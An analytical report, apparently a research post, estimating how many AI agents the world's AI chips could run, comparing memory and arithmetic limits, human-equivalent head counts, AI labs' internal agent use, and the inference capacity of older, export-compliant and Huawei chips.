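Token prices avoid part of this problem, because a provider has to cover the cost of memory as well as arithmetic. Moonshot charges $4.00 per million output tokens for K2.6, a price Epoch AI guesses is close to cost. At that price, an agent that writes 35 tokens a second, or 126,000 an hour, costs about 50 cents an hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or $1.8 million an hour. At K2.6's price, 6% of that hourly spending would pay for about 220,000 agents.

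This is about half of the 460,000 from the rack calculation, partly because OpenAI's stock was smaller for most of 2025 than at the end of the year. The method is too rough to expect such close agreement. It ignores charges for input, and including them would lower the number of agents. It also assumes that research agents use context lengths similar to those of Moonshot's customers.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimated token output from the chips' arithmetic speed, assuming that 480,000 H100-equivalents ran inference at 5% to 30% of their peak. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, this gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also estimated about 20 trillion a day from the number of messages ChatGPT sends, and combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

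The total is 220 million tokens a second, enough for about 6 million agents at 35 tokens a second each. Epoch AI compared this total with the tokens a person would need for a day's work and estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by a guess at the human brain's computing speed gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI acknowledges that chips would use less of their arithmetic capacity with long contexts, and suggests modelling total memory bandwidth instead.

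By October 2026, Epoch AI was starting its estimates from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose supply limits the production of AI chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could build with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the underlying report, which also uses serving benchmarks and the cost of an hour of agent work, estimates that these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. On efficient open models, the number would be in the billions. Li and Bye caution that delays in building data centres could postpone the use of this hardware.

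### The world's memory bandwidth

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had reached 70 million TB/s by March 2026 and was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that arithmetic capacity has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The average chip's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed has therefore been rising, partly because of the switch from the H100 to the H200, even though the ratio fell slightly from the H100 to the GB200.

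Epoch AI calculated the total bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips of each kind by their published bandwidth. The hardest part was separating the H100 from the H200, because NVIDIA's financial reports combine them. Epoch AI used trade reports and company statements to estimate that the H200's share of shipments rose from around 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in early 2025. Using other versions of the chips gives a range of 68 to 75 million TB/s.

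Measured this way, the world's stock equals about 21 million H100s, almost the same as the 20 million we get when measuring by arithmetic. The match is a coincidence of timing, since the two totals grow at different rates. It also may not hold for any single company, whose mix of chips may differ from the world's.

The total includes shipped chips that are not yet operating. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The total excludes chips from smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras.

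The 70 million TB/s equals the memory bandwidth of about 121,500 GB200 racks. At 800 agents per rack, the world could run almost 100 million K2.6 agents with 128,000-token contexts. If a fifth of the chips were not yet installed, the count would fall to about 80 million. The real number would be lower still, because many older chips are in eight-chip servers, which can run fewer agents per chip.

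### How many tokens Blackwell racks can produce

Epoch AI also estimated how many output tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce at the end of 2025. It assumed 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, about 40% of the world's arithmetic capacity, all running K2.6 with the corrections for real performance. Dividing its totals by 35 tokens a second per agent gives the number of agents these chips could run.

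| Request (input and output tokens) | Output tokens per second | Agents at 35 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The contexts in the last row are closest to those of long-running research agents, but the figure of 14 million is too low for such agents because it is based on Epoch AI's single-turn requests. In these requests, the racks process all 128,000 input tokens afresh for every reply, which takes up about 95% of the arithmetic.

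Prefix caching avoids most of this work. If the racks keep every context in the cache and the agents read nothing new, the earlier range of 800 to 2,600 agents per rack gives 38 to 125 million agents in total. That is about 3 to 9 times the single-turn figure for the same context length.

Some of each request is always new, which mainly affects the upper end of the range. Suppose 5% of a 128,000-token request is new and the agent writes 1,000 tokens in reply. With Epoch AI's corrections, arithmetic would then limit a GB200 rack to about 1,900 agents, and the upper end would fall to around 90 million. Speculative decoding could raise the lower end, which was calculated without it.

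The 570 million in the first row has the opposite problem, because few research agents could work with 8,000-token contexts. All these counts also assume that the racks run only research copies. The research firm Exponential View estimates that providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens a second, including input, so research copies would compete with a large existing business for the same chips.

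Epoch AI expected the world's token capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, about as fast as arithmetic capacity, because it thought bandwidth, which grows faster, would eventually stop being the limit. This is plausible for single-turn requests, whose long prefill uses a lot of arithmetic. Li's later estimate of 4.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026 is the better guide for agents with cached contexts, although that pace will probably slow.

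### One stock counted three ways

The same 48,000 racks can support very different numbers of agents depending on the metric. The table assumes K2.6 with 128,000 tokens already in each cache, 35 tokens a second for every agent that is writing, and no new input.

The arithmetic and bandwidth rows give the number of agents that can write at the same time. The capacity row gives the number whose context can stay in HBM, including agents waiting for a tool, if no memory is reserved for working space. With the lower bandwidth figure, memory capacity becomes the limit once agents spend less than about 22% of their time writing.

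| Metric | Total for 48,000 racks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on active weights, published speed | 42 million quadrillion 4-bit operations/s | 19 billion |
| Arithmetic including attention, with Epoch AI's corrections | Same racks, with attention at 8 bits | 240 million |
| Memory bandwidth at 90% efficiency, with a 5 ms delay | 28 million TB/s | 125 million |
| Memory bandwidth with Epoch AI's corrections | 28 million TB/s | 38 million |
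| Memory capacity | 800,000 TB | 170 million |

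## Why a human-equivalent head count misleads

Forecasters often convert the number of copies into a number of human researchers, because readers can picture 100,000 researchers more easily than a quantity of tokens. The conversion compares how fast the copies write with how fast a person thinks. Nobody has measured human thought in tokens, so the result depends heavily on assumptions.

If 36 GB200 racks each run 800 Kimi K2.6 agents at 35 tokens a second, as in the earlier calculation with Epoch AI's corrections, they run 28,800 copies in total and write about 1 million tokens a second. Depending on the assumptions, these racks could count as 10,000 researchers or more than a million.

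### From tokens to people

In the AI 2027 forecast, Dean treats 230 tokens a second as around 20 times human thinking speed, which puts a person at a little over 10 tokens a second. Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed about 100 tokens a minute, roughly a sixth of that rate. Ordinary speech, at around 150 words or 200 tokens a minute, falls between the two, but it is a poor guide to thinking speed because people also think in pictures and hunches that they never put into words.

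A head count also needs an allowance for wasted tokens and for working hours:

human-equivalents = tokens per second × share of tokens that count ÷ human tokens per second × (copies' working hours ÷ a person's working hours)

The share that counts is lower if agents fail often, check one another's work or launch subagents that duplicate effort. In OpenAI's follow-up *Research acceleration* report (2026), agents succeeded at an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, each success uses the tokens of nearly three attempts. If a second agent used as many tokens again to check each attempt, each success would use the tokens of almost six. Dean guessed that for a different purpose, producing training data, OpenAI had to generate about 16 tokens for each one worth keeping.

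A share of one in ten is therefore possible, but it may be too low. People also follow bad ideas and check their work, and a rate of human thought already includes that time, so the discount should cover only waste beyond the human level.

The table applies these choices to the 36 racks. The last two rows assume that copies work 24 hours a day and people work eight.

| Assumption | Person thinks at 10 tokens/s | Person thinks at 100 tokens/min |
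|---|---|---|
| Every token counts | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| One token in ten counts | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Every token counts, longer hours | 300,000 | 1.8 million |
| One token in ten counts, longer hours | 30,000 | 180,000 |

Epoch AI earlier estimated 7 million digital workers from 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 2.7 million tokens per worker. That is more than nine times what a person would think in eight hours at AI 2027's rate. At Epoch AI's tokens per worker, the racks would count as about 32,000 workers.

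Including input tokens by mistake makes the head count absurdly high. OpenAI engineer Peter Steinberger's three-person team ran 100 coding agents for 30 days. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, the agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. That is 233,000 tokens a second, which would equal 23,000 people at AI 2027's rate, or 140,000 at Aschenbrenner's.

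Nearly all of those tokens were probably input, since the average request used about 79,000. If each reply averaged 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier estimate for coding sessions, each agent wrote about 29 tokens a second. The 100 agents would then count as about 290 people at AI 2027's rate.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A thousand researchers bring different training and habits to a problem. A thousand copies of one model share the same weights, so they are likely to miss the same things. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much this reduces the value of asking many sources the same question. If each copy's estimate is equally uncertain and the correlation between any two copies' errors is r, then averaging N copies is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

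effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies are worth about 3.3 independent ones. Even at 0.01 they are worth only 91.

A model's average success rate isn't enough to predict how much repeated attempts will help. Suppose a model succeeds at 35% of tasks. If every attempt at every task has an independent 35% chance of success, five attempts per task will solve about 88% of tasks. If the model can always do 35% of the tasks and never the rest, five attempts will still solve only 35%. Real agents are presumably somewhere in between.

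The best available figure on shared errors is for different models rather than copies of one. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* tested how agents apply company policies. When two models from different laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells AI evaluation services, and applying company policies is not AI research. Still, copies of one model have more in common than models from different companies, so they probably share even more errors. Using another company's model as a checker may also provide less independence than an operator expects.

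Correlation between copies matters much less when each has a different task. A thousand copies can fix a thousand different bugs, although they may all introduce the same kind of fault.

### Why speed does not add up across copies

A head count based on total tokens treats a few fast copies and many slow ones as equal. If one person counts as ten tokens a second, Dean's arrangement with 1.76 million copies at 45 tokens a second comes to 7.9 million human-equivalents, and the one with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second comes to 6.9 million. The slower arrangement therefore appears slightly better.

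A fast copy would finish a million tokens of reasoning, with each step depending on the one before, in about 1.2 hours. A slow copy would take about 6.2 hours, and adding more slow copies would not shorten the wait. Dean avoids this confusion by giving the number of copies and their speed separately.

### Experiments on the same chips

AI researchers use much of their computing power for experiments, and adding more copies of a researcher does not add chips for running experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments. Dean assumed that experiments took only 4% that year and training runs another 40%. The difference may be partly due to different definitions of an experiment.

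Even with Dean's lower figures, a large population of copies would have little hardware per copy for experiments. The forecast allots 10,000 H100s to experiments in 2024 and assumes, in a separate check, that OpenAI had 1,000 employees, which gives each employee ten H100s. For early 2027, it allots experiments 14% of 7 million H100-equivalents, or 3.3 for each of the 300,000 copies. If each copy counts as 20 people because of its speed, each human equivalent has only a sixth of an H100. A company could hardly expect 6 million researchers' worth of progress from that much hardware unless its copies designed experiments that needed much less compute.

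The same problem limits the 36 racks. They contain 2,592 chips and could run 28,800 copies, so each copy takes up 0.09 of a chip. If each copy also launches one experiment a day that uses eight chips for an hour, it needs another third of a chip on average. The racks can then support only about 6,100 copies, and experiments use almost 80% of the chips. Larger experiments would reduce the number of copies further, and copies would spend more time waiting for a free chip.

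OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports that when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A company with that much work waiting for chips can't run more agents without taking chips from other work.

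OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its members. These answers suggest that the staff would rather lose a given percentage of their colleagues than the same percentage of their computing power.

### How many agents the laboratories run

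In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is close to the number of copies on the 36 racks, although Anthropic's models may need far more hardware per agent than Kimi K2.6.

These agents don't seem to write continuously, judging by the platform's monitoring data. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 1,100 decisions a day, or one every 80 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per decision, the average agent would write 12.5 tokens a second, about a third of the rate assumed for the racks. The agents could spend the rest of the time using tools, running experiments or waiting for a person.

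Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On Epoch AI's scale, "led" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Most of the remaining work was collaboration, in which Claude did large parts of a task under close direction. Calling each of the 30,000 agents a researcher would therefore credit them with a lot of judgement that people still supplied.

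OpenAI counts agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time. In mid-August its agents worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a later figure of 5.7 per researcher per day, up from 0.5. The later figure equals fewer than two agents per researcher running around the clock. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at some point in the day, and over a tenth ran at least 16, so counting peak sessions would give a much larger head count.

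Spending has grown even faster. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Edelman and Emberson estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices (what outside developers pay), had been doubling roughly every month. The median researcher's daily use rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The last increase was only 62%, but use at the 90th percentile doubled to $23,000.

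If the median researcher's agents ran for 5.7 workdays, $2,400 comes to about $53 per agent-hour, compared with the earlier estimate of 50 cents based on Kimi K2.6's price. At $53, 6% of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025 would pay for about 2,000 agents instead of 220,000. The comparison is crude because API prices include a profit margin, the 50-cent estimate leaves out input charges, and the median researcher's agents may run for less time than the average. Steinberger's agents cost about $18 an hour, or $4 without the faster service he chose. Running copies of frontier models may therefore cost many times as much as an estimate based on an efficient open model.

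### How much of the work is good enough

The survey of OpenAI's staff can be used to make a rough conversion from agents to people without relying on thinking speeds. If a team of ten would accept shrinking to six to keep its agents, those six must expect to do the work of ten with the agents' help. The agents then contribute about two-thirds of a person's work for each remaining researcher. At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, one agent-workday would be worth about an eighth of a human one.

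This is a stated preference, and a team of six would also have more computing power per person than a team of ten. But the other evidence also points to a large discount. OpenAI found that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that success depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
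| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Staff credited humans with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

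Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A set of 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the successors to these two and four other models still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

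A model that scores 65% can't be counted as 65% of an employee, because a colleague might finish a good draft in ten minutes or might find errors that affect the whole draft and start again. The test is also small, and writing for a research institute differs from training models. Still, the test shows that a copy can run all day at several times human speed without replacing one member of staff.

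Evidence on overall progress is more favourable to the agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic with access to its internal data and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a range of about 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

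Research progress depends on chips as well as labour, and some steps have to happen in order, so twice the researchers would usually produce less than twice the progress. The 30,000 agents could therefore contribute much more labour than Anthropic's existing staff and still only double the pace.

### What a head count can still do

A rough head count can distinguish a tool that helps a few people from a workforce larger than any laboratory's. If 30,000 agents were each worth an eighth of a researcher, together they would equal 3,750 researchers. That estimate combines data from two companies and could be off by a factor of several, but even a third of it, 1,250 researchers, would be a large research organisation.

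Growth rates are more reliable than totals, because the assumed human thinking speed cancels out if a company counts its agents the same way every month. They become less reliable as models improve, because an agent in December may accomplish more than one in June with the same number of tokens.

For some purposes, the number of copies doesn't need to be converted to a human equivalent. Anyone supervising 30,000 agents needs to know there are 30,000 of them, however much each contributes. Mint reports that Anthropic's software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

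### Better units

The most direct measure of a chip stock is its output in tokens per second at a stated speed per agent. For the 36 racks, this would be 1 million tokens a second at 35 tokens a second per agent, running Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token contexts. The total means little without the speed and context length. Another forecaster can check this figure against a benchmark, but can't do the same for a head count of human-equivalent researchers. However, a token from a weak model counts as much as one from a strong model, and a model that reasons at length appears more productive than one that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens.

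Tasks completed per day are a closer measure of useful work than a head count. Suppose each of the 28,800 copies attempted one two-to-four-hour task every hour. At OpenAI's success rate of 46%, they would complete about 318,000 tasks a day. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that apparently finished work can need substantial correction. If a person spent 15 minutes checking each attempt, the checks would occupy 21,600 people full time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

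Task counts also depend on who chooses the tasks. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved, so its success rates don't measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a fixed set of freelance projects instead, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test appeared, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

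Cost per accepted result includes failures and checking:

cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts accepted

Artificial Analysis tested models on 91 tasks from simulated office projects lasting several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 cost over $31 per task and met every requirement on 3% of the tasks, or about $1,000 per fully correct result. If checking each attempt cost another $50, each fully correct result would cost about $2,700. Cutting the cost of running the model to almost nothing would then save less than 40%, while doubling the share of fully correct results would save half.

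This unit works best where a customer can approve the work or a test can check it. In research, a careful experiment that disproves an idea may be worth as much as one that confirms it, and the value of either may become clear only months later. Forecasters therefore still need to describe the chips' capacity in tokens at a stated speed, and to judge the value of those tokens using separate evidence from completed research.

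## What older and export-compliant accelerators can run

Companies keep AI chips for years after better ones appear. Chinese companies also own chips that NVIDIA weakened to comply with US export rules, and chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Most of these chips fall further behind the H100 in arithmetic than in memory, so H100-equivalents are a poor guide to how many agents they can run.

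| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Chips in the scale-up domain | Shortest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 2.0 | 80 | 8 | 16-bit |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 8 | 8-bit |
| H800 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 80 | 8, with slower links | 8-bit |
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 96 | 8 | 8-bit |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 141 | 8 | 8-bit |
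| Ascend 910B | About 330 at 16-bit | Under 1.6 | 64 | 8 | 16-bit |
| Ascend 910C | About 760 at 16-bit | 3.2 | 128 | 384 | 16-bit |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (2,000 at 4-bit) | 4.0 | 144 | Up to 8,192 | 4-bit |
| B300, for comparison | 4,500 (13,500 at 4-bit) | 8.0 | 288 | 8, or 72 in a GB300 rack | 4-bit |

The memory figures for the 910C and 950DT come from Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and NVIDIA. The 910B's bandwidth is an estimate from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. The arithmetic speeds of the H20, 910B and 910C are calculated from the H100-equivalents in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The H20's memory figures are its commonly published specifications.

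A chip that can't multiply 4-bit numbers can still store weights in 4 bits and expand them to a format it supports just before use. This saves memory and bandwidth but does not speed up the arithmetic.

### The H20 against the H100

NVIDIA sold the H20 in China after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The chip has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more bandwidth and 20% more memory. A company would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100 for training, which consists mostly of arithmetic. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference.

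How much the H20's extra memory bandwidth helps depends on the workload. In short-context decoding with 8-bit weights, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of 37 tokens on the H20, compared with 295 on the H100. A chat service with large batches would therefore gain little from the extra bandwidth.

Long-running agents use the chip differently. Suppose a server with eight chips runs Kimi K2.6 for agents with 128,000 tokens of context:

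1. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. The weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits, which leaves 140 GB, enough for 31 contexts of 4.5 GB each.
2. Eight H20s have 768 GB, which leaves 268 GB, enough for 59 contexts.
3. When the memory is full, each decoding step has to read nearly all of it. With Epoch AI's corrections (30% of published bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds), this takes about 85 milliseconds on either server, so each agent receives about 12 tokens a second.

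The table repeats the calculation for other chips, without reserving any working space.

| Eight chips | H100-equivalents | Contexts that fit | Tokens per second for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.5 | 31 | 7 |
| H100 or H800 | 8 | 31 | 12 |
| H20 | 1.2 | 59 | 10–12 |
| H200 | 8 | 139 | 10 |
| Ascend 910C | 6.1 | 116 | 7 |

The H20 server runs almost twice as many agents as the H100 server at a similar speed. Counting agents per H100-equivalent would therefore underestimate the H20's capacity by a factor of about 13. But K2.6 exaggerates the H20's lead because it barely fits on eight H100s, leaving little memory for contexts. With a small model that leaves most of the memory free, the H20 would hold only about 20% more contexts than the H100.

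The range for the H20's speed reflects K2.6's compressed attention, which needs about 240 operations per byte of cache. An H20 can perform only 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, compared with almost 600 for an H100, so arithmetic speed limits the H20's attention calculations. Grouped-query attention with eight heads per group needs only about 16 operations per byte, so the H20 can use its full bandwidth on models with that design.

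The H20 is much slower than the H100 at prefill. At 65% of peak arithmetic speed, the H20 server takes about 16 seconds to read 128,000 new tokens, and the H100 server takes 2.4 seconds. With prefix caching, an agent that returns with 5% new input needs about 1.3 seconds of arithmetic on the H20 server and 0.2 seconds on the H100 server. If every agent reads that much new input for each 1,000 tokens it writes, arithmetic limits the H20 server to about 49 agents at 10 tokens a second each, which is still more than the 31 that fit on the H100 server.

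An operator with both kinds of chip could move the prefill to the H100s. One H100 server has enough arithmetic throughput to do this for about eight full H20 servers. An operator with only H20s should avoid deleting the caches of waiting agents, because an H20 server could recompute only about 225 of them an hour even if it did nothing else.

Direct tests of this comparison are hard to find. SemiAnalysis lists the H200, but not the H20, among the chips for its AgentX benchmark. LMSYS reported a fivefold gain from HiSparse on H20s, which shows that moving caches out of HBM can help these chips, but the test did not compare them with H100s.

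The H200 provides a cleaner test because it adds memory to the H100 without changing its arithmetic. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC, the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, a larger gain than its 43% advantage in bandwidth. Extra room for caches could explain the difference, because with 8-bit weights on a single chip, the model leaves 10 GB free on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200. More arithmetic can't explain the gain, though 1.9 times is the maximum and other settings gained less.

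### How Huawei's chips perform

The Ascend 910C has about 77% of the H100's arithmetic speed, 96% of its bandwidth and 60% more memory. Measurements of its inference performance differ. An article quoted by the computer engineer Glenn Lockwood puts it at 60% of the H100's, citing research at DeepSeek. Zuo and colleagues at Huawei report 1,943 output tokens a second per 910C when decoding DeepSeek R1 on CloudMatrix with contexts of about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's service averaged about 1,850 output tokens a second per H800 in early 2025.

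Huawei's result suggests that the 910C can match the H800 at decoding, as expected from their similar bandwidths. But Huawei ran a controlled benchmark, while DeepSeek's average came from a live service. Both results also depended on software that engineers had tuned for one family of models.

Most users of Huawei's Ascend chips have to rely on CANN, Huawei's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA programming software. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek returned to NVIDIA. Switching away from NVIDIA is easier for inference than for training, because a company can tune a few calculations and then repeat them for every user.

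Huawei's 2026 chips split inference between two versions of the Ascend 950 that use the same compute die. The 950PR handles prefill and uses cheaper memory with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, while the 950DT handles decode and uses HBM, which is scarcer. At $20,000, which is Epoch AI's guess at its price, the 950DT has about 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar. A B300 at $40,000 has the same bandwidth per dollar but does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. This comparison leaves out the cost of power and of connecting twice as many 950DTs.

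Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to buy at least 160,000 950DTs and use them mainly for inference. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed the plan. That many chips would equal about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput and 191,000 in memory bandwidth.

Communication across Huawei's 8,192-chip domain could still be slow, because Huawei connects the chips in several layers and data for a distant chip crosses shared links that may be congested. In NVIDIA's 72-chip rack, by contrast, every chip can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Spreading a model's experts over hundreds of Huawei's chips works well only if the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips.

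### How quickly old chips lose their value

The usual argument for keeping old chips is that memory improves more slowly than arithmetic speed. An analysis on the electronics site ALLPCB found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. On those trends, a four-year-old chip would have about 30% of a new chip's arithmetic speed but about half its memory capacity and bandwidth.

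Memory in recent chips has improved much faster than the older trend implies. The H100, released in 2022, has 15% of the memory bandwidth and 28% of the memory capacity of Rubin, released in 2026. It has about 11% of Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic speed, if Rubin runs 8-bit operations at half its 4-bit speed. The H100 has therefore fallen slightly less far behind in memory than in arithmetic.

Switching to a smaller, more efficient model can raise an old server's capacity more than several generations of newer hardware would. At 4 bits, the weights of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash take up 276 GB. Its cache reportedly needs about 0.11 GB for 128,000 tokens, so eight A100s would have room for about 3,200 such contexts, compared with 31 for K2.6. This calculation leaves out other parts of the cache, and someone would have to make the model run well on the A100, which lacks 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

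Older chips fall furthest behind on models that don't fit in one server's memory. On AgentX, NVIDIA claims that a GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 server for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times for Kimi K3. At 4 bits, V4 Pro's weights fit in the H200 server's memory but K3's do not, so the operator has to split K3 across servers, and the links between servers are much slower than those within one. Poor tuning of K3 for the H200's generation may also explain part of the gap.

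Developers have little reason to keep improving code for chips that few customers buy, and missing those improvements can greatly reduce a chip's throughput. Even on a new GB300 rack, one serving program produced 9,228 tokens a second per chip while another produced 1,920 at about the same speed per user, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI. For an old chip, missing an optimisation of that size is equivalent to falling another generation or two behind in hardware.

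Physical failures reduce a stock more slowly, but one failed chip can stop a whole server from running a model that needs all eight of its chips. If 5% of chips fail permanently each year and the owner can't replace them, 77% of the chips still work after five years, but only 13% of eight-chip servers have all eight working. Engineers would have to move working chips between servers to make full sets. This is harder with smuggled chips because, as ChinaTalk notes, NVIDIA would not service a cluster built from them.

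### Spare power and full sites

Whether an owner should keep running old chips depends on what else could use the electricity. If there is power to spare, the purchase price no longer matters, and a chip is worth running as long as the value of its output covers the cost of electricity and upkeep.

Data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia pay about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). An older chip such as the H200 would use 7.5 cents of electricity an hour if it drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. NVIDIA claims that the GB300 rack cuts the cost per token to as little as a tenth of the H200's. If competition then pushed the H200's rent down from $2 to 20 cents an hour, the owner would have 12.5 cents left after electricity for cooling, staff and repairs.

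At a site with no spare power, every old chip takes the place of a new one. Going by the AgentPerf results in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a megawatt of GB300s runs about 58,800 more agents than a megawatt of H200s. A megawatt supplies about 1,060 GB300s, which would cost $43 million at $40,000 each. If an agent is worth 50 cents an hour, the value implied by K2.6's price, the extra agents would pay for the chips in about two months. Even at 5 cents an hour, they would do so in less than two years. Racks, networks and installation would lengthen both periods.

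There is less pressure to replace old chips if agents can work slowly. At 10 tokens a second, one GB300 may replace only 6 to 8 H200s, as calculated earlier. That would make it 3.5 to 4.6 times as productive per megawatt as an H200, compared with 24 times at AgentPerf's 30 tokens a second.

| Owner's situation | Best use of old chips |
|---|---|
| Spare power | Keep running them while income exceeds electricity and upkeep |
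| Full site, new chips available | Replace them, soonest where agents need high speed |
| Full site, no new chips available | Keep running them on models that suit their memory |

Chinese companies are mostly short of chips rather than power, so they have good reason to keep old ones. Yet ABC Color reports that Tencent estimated Chinese computing centres use their GPUs less than 30% of the time on average. A count of agents based on the whole stock is therefore the number that could run if the owners found enough suitable work and made the chips available to whoever had that work.

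### Counting China's chips

ChinaTalk estimates that China could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. The rest are roughly 900,000 from Chinese makers, 460,000 from legal imports and 450,000 from smuggling. A separate estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models need, came to nearly the same total.

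Epoch AI's counts leave out rented chips. Its *AI chips* estimates from customs and production records that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's database of AI chip owners puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025 because it excludes smuggled chips.

Smuggling is the most uncertain part. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

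- Court cases and news investigations allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, worth some 280,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. After adjusting for false or failed cases, and assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, Epoch AI arrives at 530,000.
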